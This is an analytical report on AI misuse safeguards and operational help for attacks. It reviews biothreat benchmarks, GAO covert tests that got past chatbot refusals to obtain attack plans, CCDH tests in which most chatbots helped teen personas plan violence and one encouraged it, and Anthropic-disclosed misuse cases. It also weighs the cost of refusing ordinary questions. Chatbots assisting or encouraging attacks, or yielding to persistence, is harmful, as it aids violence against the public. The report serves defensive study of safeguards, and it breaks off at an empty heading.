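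Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that important parts of a biological threat chain "are not strictly biological in nature". These parts still depend on the biology. For instance, the choice of production method affects what an attacker has to conceal. The researchers also say that models gave large amounts of operational assistance in some of their earlier experiments, but confidentiality prevents them from describing those experiments, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

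To build the benchmark, ten biosecurity experts divided a bacterial attack into nine categories and 117 tasks. They labelled each task as technical, operational or a mixture, and gave obtaining permits as an example of an operational task. Acquisition was the largest category, with 24 tasks, ahead of production with 20. Seven experts and eight people without much biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask for each task. The group included non-experts because the framework is meant to represent attackers of different abilities. Ackerman and colleagues expect low-skilled attackers to benefit more from AI than skilled ones, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the worry about skilled actors.

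The framework still leaves out much ordinary operational help. The researchers asked for tasks specific to biological weapons and removed questions that would apply to terrorism in general, saving them for possible use in other benchmarks. They did this partly because, when many questions test the same general ability, a single improvement in a model can look like progress on dozens of separate risks. The choice is reasonable for a biology benchmark, but like a classifier that sorts requests by subject, the benchmark is likely to miss questions about deliveries or schedules.

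In the second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) cut more than 7,000 candidate items to 1,010 by keeping only those that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. An answer might not be online at all, or it might take hours to assemble or require extra analysis. This filter addresses the objection that AI adds nothing to a search engine. If operational items passed it, a good model could save a person considerable work on at least some operational questions.

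*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with one unnamed open model. Fifteen experts, some technical and some operational, graded 942 answers. The overall risk score combined how hazardous, accurate and complete an answer was, and was adjusted for its originality and how readily a user would accept it. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower of two risk thresholds, and fewer than 2% crossed the higher.

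Results were similar for acquisition, which is largely operational, and production, which is largely technical, with 5.3% and 9.1% of answers above the lower threshold. Across all nine categories, the share ranged from 3.4% to 19.4%, but some categories were very small. Operational security (avoiding detection) had the lowest share, and the percentages imply that this was one answer out of 29. Answers in this category were also the least accurate.

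Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the risk was spread fairly evenly across categories and that the developer should improve safeguards in all of them. That is good advice for a model with this risk profile, but one pilot cannot show that other models have the same profile. The pilot graded only the content of the answers, so it also cannot show whether a commercial developer's safeguards would have blocked operational answers less often than technical ones.

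### What other benchmarks measure

Most current biological benchmarks focus on science. *BioTIER* (2026), the refusal benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra improved, covers topics such as toxin engineering, disease models and the biology of viruses. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) uses eight risk categories for computational biological design tasks, derived from international treaties, health guidance and government rules. Both cover serious dangers, but a model could do well on such tests and still give excellent help with procurement.

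*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends that a benchmark's tasks match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Taken literally, this would require operational tasks as well as biological ones, because real projects also fail at stages that aren't biological. OpenAI has said that its biological evaluations cover all the stages in its framework, including acquisition, but the example it gives, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is troubleshooting laboratory processes.

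Even a test of planning may have little to do with operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a 2026 trial in which 20 novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Graders scored the laboratory protocol on 14 weighted indicators, and the trial did not consider whether participants could get materials or equipment. With so few participants, the estimates are uncertain, and a single plan could shift a group's average considerably. Because every participant had an AI model, the trial could compare the models only with each other, not with a search engine.

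Studies may neglect operational tasks partly because they are harder to score. A biology question usually has a correct answer that a computer can check. The right answer to a question about permits or deliveries depends on the country, the date and the person asking, and often several answers are acceptable. Multiple-choice tests suit such questions poorly, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) criticises them for representing real threats badly, because actual attackers face open-ended problems. The Nemesys benchmark uses open-ended questions, but each expert must then read hundreds of long answers for every model. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls Nemesys an important step towards modelling operational risk, but notes that it has no explicit scale for how a user's requests escalate. Such a scale would be useful for operational help, because a sequence of questions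 may look harmful even when each question looks harmless alone.

General terrorism tests can cover some of what biological benchmarks omit. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Even if a developer combined the scores from such a test and a biological benchmark, the result would not show how a model responds to a request that is part of a biological plot but does not mention biology.

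## Tests that asked public chatbots for attack plans

Several of the uplift studies removed the model's safeguards, so they show what the model can do but not what the public can get from it. In 2026 two organisations published tests of commercial chatbots with their safeguards in place. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to obtain whole attack plans. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, asked for planning help while posing as teenagers who had already signalled an interest in violence.

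### Four covert tests by the GAO

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the GAO to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. After consulting experts, the GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario. Investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The GAO labelled the results with letters instead of product names, so readers can't use them to rank the companies.

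*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full report, describes how the investigators ran the tests. They used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Each test was to end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it produced none. All four tests ended in under 12 hours.

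Because of this stopping rule, the tests show whether a persistent person could eventually get a plan, but not how often such attempts succeed. If half of such attempts succeeded, all four tests would still succeed one time in 16. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, quotes Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, as saying that the testing was not "a statistically significant sample". The four successes do show that, in spring 2026, the safeguards on each of these platforms could fail.

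### What the GAO obtained and how it checked it

All four platforms suggested a method and a specific location. Two gave an exact date and time, one gave only a season, and one gave no timing. ABC News also reported that some of the material covered acquisition and avoiding police attention, and that one platform produced a timeline of preparations. So the investigators obtained a good deal of operational help along with the technical content. Operational help probably made up most of the plan in the grid scenario, which did not involve building a bomb.

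The GAO could check operational details in ways that most written uplift studies cannot. Brinsa reports that investigators visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger reporting requirements. They also consulted a bomb squad commander and a continuity specialist from an association of electric companies. They did not build or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. The GAO calls a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, though traffic, bad weather or the police could still cause the attack to fail.

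The checks also found mistakes. One map had roads in the wrong places, and in another case investigators found an obstacle at the site that would have made the plan harder to carry out (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Both mistakes were operational, which fits Anthropic's finding that its model's plans were often too optimistic about practical obstacles. But the GAO may have found only operational mistakes because it could not safely test bomb instructions the way it could inspect a site.

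The GAO stated that the platforms took hours to assemble existing information that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is effectively a claim about uplift, and it is plausible for operational work in particular, since much of planning is gathering public facts about places, dates and rules. However, the GAO did not time anyone doing the same work without a chatbot, so the weeks or months are an estimate.

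### Which requests triggered the safeguards

According to Brinsa, the investigators first tried prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and got past the safeguards only later. For the requests that the platforms at first refused, the tests therefore show a robustness failure, not a coverage gap.

Each test involved many requests, though, and the GAO's public summary does not show whether the technical or the operational ones triggered the safeguards. Mascaro reports that in one of the bombing tests, the platform at first refused to give detailed information about constructing and detonating the device, which is technical content. She does not mention whether it also refused to help with the schedule. If it gave that help freely, the test would show a coverage gap as well as a robustness failure, because the investigators would have had to overcome the safeguards only for the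 technical requests.

The two grid tests are some evidence against a wide coverage gap, because safeguards reacted in both even though the tests probably involved much less hazardous science. The safeguards may have reacted to the subject of attacking infrastructure, to questions about weapons or to the operational requests themselves. Any of these would mean that the safeguards cover more than dangerous science, but only the last would show that they detect operational help.

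OpenAI told the GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy expectations, Brinsa reports. More than 99% of the responses therefore met OpenAI's standard, yet the GAO judged that ChatGPT, like the other platforms, had produced a feasible plan.

The three bad responses may have contained the information that mattered, while the other 322 were refusals, general remarks and harmless facts. In that case the safeguard worked nearly all the time but failed when it was most needed. Or the plan may have come mainly from the acceptable responses, each harmless by itself. OpenAI's policy, at least when reviewers apply it to one response at a time, would then not cover the plan that the responses add up to. One would expect this kind of coverage gap with operational help. OpenAI may also have graded more leniently than the GAO did.

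The GAO could narrow this down without releasing any prompts. It would need to sort its requests into technical and operational ones and publish how many of each the platforms refused before investigators tried to get past the safeguards.

Some of the companies' enforcement came only after the chatbots had provided the plans. One company suspended the covert account after the testing. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but the GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the deletions. Suspending an account can prevent further help, but the user keeps whatever the chatbot has already provided.

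Neither scenario involved CBRN weapons, for which developers have built some of their strictest classifiers. The GAO's results probably reflect the models' trained refusals and the companies' general moderation more than those classifiers. Investigators might have found it harder to get help with a biological scenario, at least with the scientific part.

### The companies' replies to the GAO

None of the companies denied in their published replies that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can extract harmful material from a chatbot and said it took the finding seriously, although it could not verify the GAO's results. The GAO also cites a June statement by Anthropic that every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to people trying to get around it. Google said the GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains" and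 told ABC News that the testing took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

The point about older models is fair, since the tests predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and all four companies told the GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. But a new release is not evidence of better safeguards until somebody repeats the tests. OpenAI counted three poor responses, which suggests that the company sees only a small problem to fix.

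On 30 October 2026, after the date of the GAO's report but before its public release, OpenAI described new limits on the information ChatGPT provides about violence and weapons. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The limits are largely content-based. Ending a conversation because of its direction could also cover operational requests, if the system classifies planning as a sign of fixation.

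The GAO made no recommendations. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans hearings on AI risks and ways to improve safety.

### The CCDH's test with visible intent

The CCDH worked with CNN and published its results on 11 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The researchers created two accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Between November and December 2025, they tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios, including school attacks, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots were the GAO's four, excluding Grok, plus Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

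*Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the opening of the CCDH's report, gives the order of the conversations. The researchers first posed as users planning an attack, then asked about locations and weapons. Choosing a location is operational and choosing a weapon is partly technical, but neither takes advanced science. The test therefore comes close to isolating planning questions that would be unremarkable if the user had not already revealed a violent purpose.

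The CCDH scored whether each response assisted the user and whether it discouraged violence. About 75% of responses assisted the user and 12% discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses.

Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every exchange, while Claude and My AI refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, which is worse than answering a question because the user had not asked for encouragement.

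Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The researchers collected more than 700 responses, roughly 70 for each chatbot. If the responses were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, since several responses came from the same scenario. The gap between nearly always helping and usually refusing is far too large to be chance, but small differences between the other chatbots may be.

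### Why visible intent did not lead to refusals

In the CCDH's conversations, the user's earlier messages were strong evidence of a harmful purpose. That was good reason to refuse even an ordinary question about a place, but most of the products answered.

The usage policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all prohibit help with any form of violence, so the gap in their products is more likely to be in the software that enforces the policy than in the written rules. The software may have assessed each question mainly by its own wording, which would be a coverage gap in the safeguard. Or it may have detected the signs of violence but given them too little weight, which would be closer to a robustness failure. The CCDH's scores are counts of answers, so they can't be used to distinguish these causes. Still, the CCDH's results fit a coverage gap better than the GAO's do, because the chatbots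 often helped without testers having to get past a refusal first.

In late 2025, Claude and My AI refused most requests for planning help when the purpose was visible, which is evidence that a commercial chatbot's safeguards can recognise operational requests. Refusing harmful requests is only a partial measure of quality, because it doesn't measure how often a product also turns away a student writing about political violence or a hunter asking about rifles.

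The test was also relatively easy for the safeguards because the user revealed a violent purpose, which an adult professional planning harm would have every reason to hide. A product that helped despite this signal would probably also help without it, and even a product that refused may answer the same question when the signal is absent. The results for Claude and My AI therefore cannot be applied to skilled actors who are careful about what they reveal. The age on the accounts makes the comparison harder still, since some companies apply stricter settings to minors.

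### Skill and uplift in the two tests

The GAO warns that AI both fills knowledge gaps for less-skilled people and makes malicious actors faster and more efficient, but its tests do not separate the two effects. It notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, but it tested each platform only once, so it could not compare users with different levels of experience. The investigators posed as ordinary people, but they were still professionals with experts on call to judge whether the answers were any good. A real novice could easily have accepted a useless plan or given up after the first refusal.

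The CCDH used 13-year-old personas throughout, so it did not test how chatbots respond to users who present as trained scientists. It scored the chatbots' answers, not what a user could do with them, and some answers may have added little to an ordinary search. Unlike the controlled uplift studies, neither organisation's test had a control group working without a chatbot, so neither measures uplift for any user.

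A test that could do so would give engineers and laypeople the same planning task, with half of each group using a commercial chatbot and the other half a search engine. Graders would score the science and the logistics separately, and investigators could then check the practical details on site, as the GAO did. The test would have to keep the chatbot's safeguards on and record which requests they stopped. Without that record, researchers couldn't tell whether the engineers did better simply because they had fewer technical questions for the chatbot to refuse.

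## What skilled users have been found asking for

Until someone runs a test like that, the closest evidence about what skilled people want from a chatbot comes from real misuse. Developers describe some cases after banning the accounts, and police and courts disclose others after a crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases involving conventional weapons and five involving biology. Most of the people involved appear to be trained professionals.

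Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". It does not claim that the biologists, who are working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, meant any harm. When it published the cases, Anthropic knew of no other company that had disclosed misuse of its platform for biological weapons development, so there was no similar set from OpenAI or Google for comparison.

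| Case | Who asked | Main help sought | What the safeguards did | Detection, or reason for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons, Yemen | Engineering team with its own hardware | Technical (software) | Blocked many requests but not all | Internal investigation |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Someone linked to a defence manufacturer | Technical, official documents, research | Not stated | Internal investigation |
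| Drone swarm, Russia | Freelance team with university ties | Technical (software) | Not stated | Internal investigation |
| Electronic warfare, China | Defence researcher | Technical (software) | Flagged some content | Internal investigation |
| Purchasing, Russia | Procurement manager at a design bureau | Procurement, paperwork, correspondence | Not stated | Breach of usage and regional rules |
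| Weapons intelligence, China | Defence-intelligence writer | Research and briefings | Not stated | Not stated |
| Virology proposal | Virologists using a reseller's platform | Grant writing | Blocked every exchange about the proposal | Classifier block, then investigation |
| Virus adaptation study | Research scientist | Study design, data analysis, editing | Confined the work to weaker models | Not stated |
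| Second virology proposal | Scientist at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Did not block it | Not stated |
| Toxin database | State-supported researcher | Computational design | Mostly let it through | Breach of regional rules |
| Toxin redesign | Researcher in a national programme | Computational design, progress reports | Mostly let it through | Breach of regional rules |

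### Weapons engineers who lacked programmers

Most of these users wanted technical help, and only the Russian purchasing case was mainly operational. This is some evidence against the idea that people who know the science mostly need help with everything else.

The four weapons-building teams already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware, according to Anthropic. They used Claude for the software. The team in Yemen had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third review the code. When a test firing apparently failed, the team returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Chan and colleagues predicted that specialists would use AI in this way, to work faster and to troubleshoot.

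These engineers were skilled actors who lacked a second technical skill. The two-stage example had only one technical stage, but a real weapon requires several kinds of engineering, and few people are good at all of them. A rocket engineer who cannot program is a beginner at the programming stage. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise gave similar evidence.

The requests in the anti-torpedo case were more mixed. The user worked on control software, but also had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a briefing for executives, and then criticise the proposal as a hostile reviewer. Anthropic thinks Claude sped up work on both the software and the certification and compliance documents. For a manufacturer that wants to sell to a navy, winning approval is a large part of the project and involves mostly paperwork.

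Anthropic's methods may partly explain the emphasis on engineering. The company found all four weapons-building teams through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, which are more likely to turn up an account full of weapons software than one full of questions about freight.

### A professional buyer

The Russian purchasing case is the best evidence in the collection that safeguards can miss operational help. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and intermediaries, draft tenders and letters, compare prices and keep records for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic believes the likely customers were the Russian government and defence industry, though it could not confirm this for every order. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to catch because the requests "seem individually mundane".

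That fits the earlier argument that an ordinary question is little evidence about the person asking it. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic's policy already banned evading such controls to obtain weapons, yet Anthropic does not report that Claude refused any of the requests. Although the ordinary requests were hard to judge, the software also seems to have let through, or failed to connect, some whose purpose was explicit.

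The case is weaker evidence on whether scientists need this help. The user was a procurement expert who used AI to do a procurement job faster, and there is no sign that the bureau's engineers had been stuck without it. In an organisation, different people usually do the science and buy the parts, and each asks a chatbot about their own work. A lone scientist would have to do both jobs, but none of the eleven cases describes one who came to Claude mainly for logistics.

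Anthropic says the manager used AI to automate work that would otherwise have taken a clerk a great deal of manual effort. This saved labor, but a design bureau can hire a clerk, which someone working alone and in secret cannot easily do.

Anthropic found similar gaps in operational work outside weapons. In three linked surveillance cases, a Chinese state security office used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and asked for practical details of the dissidents' events abroad. Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked unevenly across the three cases. In one, Claude refused a request but gave way when the user persisted, and in another it complied over many sessions without intervention. When two Iranian security units explicitly asked Claude to profile people, it refused, but its safeguards let through many requests for software that would do the profiling.

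Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which should help with cases like the guided-weapons one. But a request for a price quotation may be no easier to classify than before.

### Biologists and a classifier built for novices

The biologists asked for help with ordinary research work, such as designing studies, analysing data, editing papers and applying for grants. As Anthropic describes the five cases, none involved asking for help with buying materials or finding out which permits applied. That isn't surprising for people with posts at established laboratories.

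Grant writing is hard to classify as scientific or operational help. An application is mostly scientific text, but its purpose is to obtain money and permission, which are operational needs. In one case, a scientist used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the proposal, which aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

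The classifiers did better in two other cases. They blocked every exchange about the first virology proposal, and Anthropic investigated because of the block and the proposal's link to a military research institute. However, the wider group behind the proposal later regained access, and Claude gave editorial help with its research. In the virus adaptation study, the classifiers kept the scientist from using Anthropic's stronger models for the work. The scientist instead exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited and mainly clerical help.

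In the two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through, which Anthropic says was "by design". The classifier was meant to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons capable of catastrophe. The researchers in these cases were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

The developer confirms that this is a coverage gap for skilled actors. It matches the weakness of thresholds written around novices, but here the classifier missed advanced science. Adding procurement and scheduling to the list of blocked topics would therefore barely affect either toxin project.

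Judging the users' intent more carefully might not have helped much either. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones can hide it. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they could have answered questions about their motives honestly while helping to build a weapon.

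### The study of 832 banned accounts

Eleven chosen cases cannot show how skill relates to risk in general. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger group, though only in cybersecurity. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped each one's behaviour onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

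They then gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, made by adding up three parts:

risk = threat from the actor + contribution of the model + observed or possible impact

Security analysts often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account would still score above zero when one factor was missing or unclear, for example when somebody had built working malware but had not yet used it on a victim. The score therefore indicates how much attention a case deserves, not the probability that an attack will succeed or the uplift against a comparison group.

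The score included the actor's technical skill, so any correlation between the two would have been partly circular. The researchers therefore removed skill from the score before comparing them, and found a correlation of 0.28. This means that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

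The highest-risk case was a 2025 espionage campaign that scored 100, the maximum. Its operators used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range. The campaign stood out because its operators coordinated the work by building a system in which an AI agent carried out one stage of an attack after another and made many of the decisions itself.

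The coordination in this campaign was itself software engineering, and the agent's tasks were technical, so the campaign does not prove that coordination matters more than technical knowledge or that operational help is the greater danger. This kind of coordination is quite different from asking a chatbot to draw up a timetable for human accomplices. Cyberattacks also take place almost entirely on computers, where an AI agent can do the work directly, but it cannot yet do physical tasks such as taking a parcel through customs.

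Demand for technical help was also very high. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help with developing capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used a model to move around inside a network they had already broken into, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The most common kind of help was therefore not the kind most closely associated with high risk, although both were technical.

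Over the year, requests for capability development fell by 12% and some kinds of activity inside victims' networks became more common. Guru and colleagues report that low- and mid-skill users increasingly asked for help with live operations as well as preparation. They use "operational" to mean carrying out an attack, and most of that work would count as technical content here. A catalogue of hacking techniques also has few categories for permits, schedules or paperwork, so the study would probably have missed much non-technical help even if people had asked for it often.

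### The soldier in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, a serving master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces blew up a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. His case is one of the few in which the public knows something about both an attacker's training and what he asked a chatbot.

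The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas asked ChatGPT both technical and operational questions. The Las Vegas sheriff said they covered quantities of explosive, purchasing and anonymity, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), also lists targets, ballistics and legality. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he asked the questions the day before he collected the vehicle.

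This mix of questions only partly fits the worry about skilled actors. A soldier with long experience asked about purchasing and the law, which military training may not cover. But he also asked technical questions, some of them fairly basic. Special forces training is broad, and the police accounts do not establish how much he knew about explosives. He may have been an expert soldier but close to a novice with the explosives his plan required.

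OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities", according to the full statement published by Scripps News. If ChatGPT gave him such warnings, it had presumably detected some risk in his questions, and it answered anyway. For those questions at least, the problem looks more like a weak response than a complete failure to detect risk.

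A reporter later put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT. It answered 21 of them, all within eight minutes, and the one it refused was technical (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025)). A content-based safeguard would be expected to refuse a technical question, but ChatGPT answered other technical questions, so the safeguard let through technical as well as operational help. The test covered one product in one week of January 2025 and doesn't show how current models would respond.

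Experts who spoke to the newspaper disagreed about how much this mattered. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing that the soldier could not have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that some of the answers were clearly ones a model should refuse to give. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said the model differed from a search engine in speed and convenience, since the soldier would have had to read through search results himself. Nobody timed a search for the same answers, so there is no baseline for the eight minutes. For questions this simple, the model may have saved him an hour or two, and that much extra searching would hardly have stopped a man willing to drive from Colorado to Nevada.

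### Planning questions from people with less training

The case of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 suggests that non-experts also ask for operational help, so such requests may not be a sign of expertise. Two people died and six others were injured. The accused, a political science student, has pleaded not guilty. No court has yet tested the claims about his use of ChatGPT, and WTXL, a Tallahassee television station, reports that his trial will not begin until June 2027.

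State authorities say ChatGPT gave the student in the FSU shooting case information about timing and location as well as weapons, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Florida Phoenix journalists reviewed 13,000 messages between the student and ChatGPT and also found questions of both kinds, News From The States reports. The categories overlap heavily with those in the Las Vegas case.

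He had some training, though far less experience than a special forces soldier. The local sheriff said he had taken part in several of the department's training programmes (Michigan Public (2025)), and an assessment by the Virginia Fusion Center, a state intelligence office, concluded that these had given him some familiarity with firearms. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson (2026)) reports that the attacker who killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026 had also allegedly used ChatGPT for this purpose. In the GAO's tests, investigators who posed as ordinary users got planning help too.

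So people with very different training ask about timing, places and purchases. Such questions are therefore a poor way to identify experts, and the argument that operational help is a concern mainly with expert users is weaker. This does not settle whether experts or novices benefit more. The technical stage of a shooting or a simple bombing is much easier than that of a biological attack, so a novice may get through it and then benefit from operational help nearly as much as an expert would.

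OpenAI responded to the Florida case much as it had to the Las Vegas one, saying that ChatGPT had given widely available factual information and had not encouraged harm. That is a reasonable point about uplift, but it does not address whether the system should have connected the questions. The student had also asked how the news media and the state treat school shooters, and had written about his despair. Each of those messages has innocent explanations, but together they were more informative than a question about when a building is busy.

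Making that connection is difficult because there are so many messages. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence. If they all come from the 13,000 that the journalists read, the prosecution considers about one message in 65 relevant, and it chose them knowing what had happened.

### The cases nobody detects

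All this evidence comes from people who were caught or identified, and how they were found affects what it contains. Classifiers flag users who write about the subjects they cover. Location checks flag people in countries where the company does not offer its service, which is how several of the biologists lost their accounts. Police find people who have already attacked someone. In the Florida case, OpenAI identified the suspect's account only after learning of the shooting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the Las Vegas sheriff doubted that the soldier's questions could have raised an alarm in advance.

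People who announce their plans are much easier to find. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a South Korean news report (박, 2026), describes a man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he intended to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the conversation, its staff reviewed it and reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty. The worry about operational help concerns a trained professional who lives in a supported country, asks only ordinary questions and doesn't say why. Such a person would not appear in any of these records.

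The number of detected cases depends on two quantities, and the published figures give only their product:

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 malicious users want technical help and another 100 want operational help. If a developer detects 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find 50 technical cases and five operational ones. Technical cases would then make up 91% of those it reports, although only half of the malicious users wanted technical help. The 69% in the study of banned accounts could be too high for this reason, or it could be about right if the developer detects both kinds equally well. There isn't enough data to tell which.

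The weak correlation between skill and risk has a similar problem. If an account attracts attention only when its user is very skilled or its activity is very harmful, unskilled users who do little harm never enter the data. The unskilled users who do appear have all done something harmful, so skill and harm will look less closely related among detected accounts than they are among all malicious users. Guru and colleagues also limited their sample to accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to one of their main findings, a rise in the share of medium- and higher-risk accounts from 33% to 56% within the year.

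Skilled people are probably better at avoiding detection, which would make misuse in general look more amateurish than it is. But Anthropic's September collection overrepresents skilled users, because the company was looking for its most notable cases, which tend to involve professionals.

Anthropic came closer to a fair sample when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial, selecting the activity by who the users were rather than what they asked. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This roughly shows how much innocent work there is alongside the worrying kind, even among users whose affiliations seem suspicious. But the review covered only institutions that Anthropic could identify, and the company did not publish how many of the efforts involved operational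 requests.

Reading a random sample of all conversations would avoid most of these biases, but malicious users are probably too rare for this to work. If one user in a million is malicious, a sample of 100,000 users has about a 90% chance of containing none. A more practical method would be to have testers send a known number of operational requests through ordinary accounts, with and without signs of a harmful purpose, and count how many the developer's systems detect. The result would depend on how realistically the testers behaved, but it would give an estimate of the share detected, which case studies cannot provide.

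## Safeguards that look beyond a single request

The simplest way to prevent more of the harmful operational help would be to refuse more operational questions. A model could decline to discuss permits, customs rules or delivery times when the subject is close to weapons, chemicals or biology. Alternatively, developers could let the model keep answering ordinary questions while they look for evidence of harm elsewhere, such as in the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the user's identity. Sellers can also check the purchase itself.

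### The cost of refusing ordinary questions

Most people who ask operational questions have legitimate reasons. Existing safeguards mostly concern hazardous science, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that even these "can create high friction for some researchers". Broader refusals would also affect importers and event organisers who have nothing to do with biology. The earlier base-rate example suggests that nearly everyone refused would be innocent.

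Legal information also has public value, because rules on dangerous materials work only if the people who handle them can learn the rules. Learning them can be hard in the United States. Batalis listed five federal mechanisms that covered biological research in December 2024, and only one of them, the programme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, applied to research without federal funding. A small private company has good reason to ask which of the five apply to it, and if a chatbot refuses to answer, the company may break a rule by mistake. Batalis's study covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and refusing to answer compliance questions could make accidents more likely.

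Similar advice is also easy to find elsewhere. Agencies publish their rules, carriers publish delivery times, and scientific papers usually list their materials. Refusing a question about permits might delay an attacker by the ten minutes it takes to find the agency's website, and it would delay every honest user just as long.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that outright refusals may lead malicious users to change their approach and become less visible. It therefore treats monitoring as a possible substitute for refusals as well as an addition to them. The argument for monitoring instead of refusing is stronger for operational questions than for dangerous science, because answering one question about freight reveals very little.

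The main reply is that a model can also combine the answers to separate questions, which the GAO estimated could save weeks or even months of work. The finished plan isn't available elsewhere, though each answer may be. That is a good reason for a model to refuse to assemble a plan for an attack, but a weak reason to refuse each question that might contribute to one. The developer needs context to tell the two apart, since a question about delivery times is more worrying after a threat than after a discussion of a laboratory's budget.

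### Reading the whole conversation

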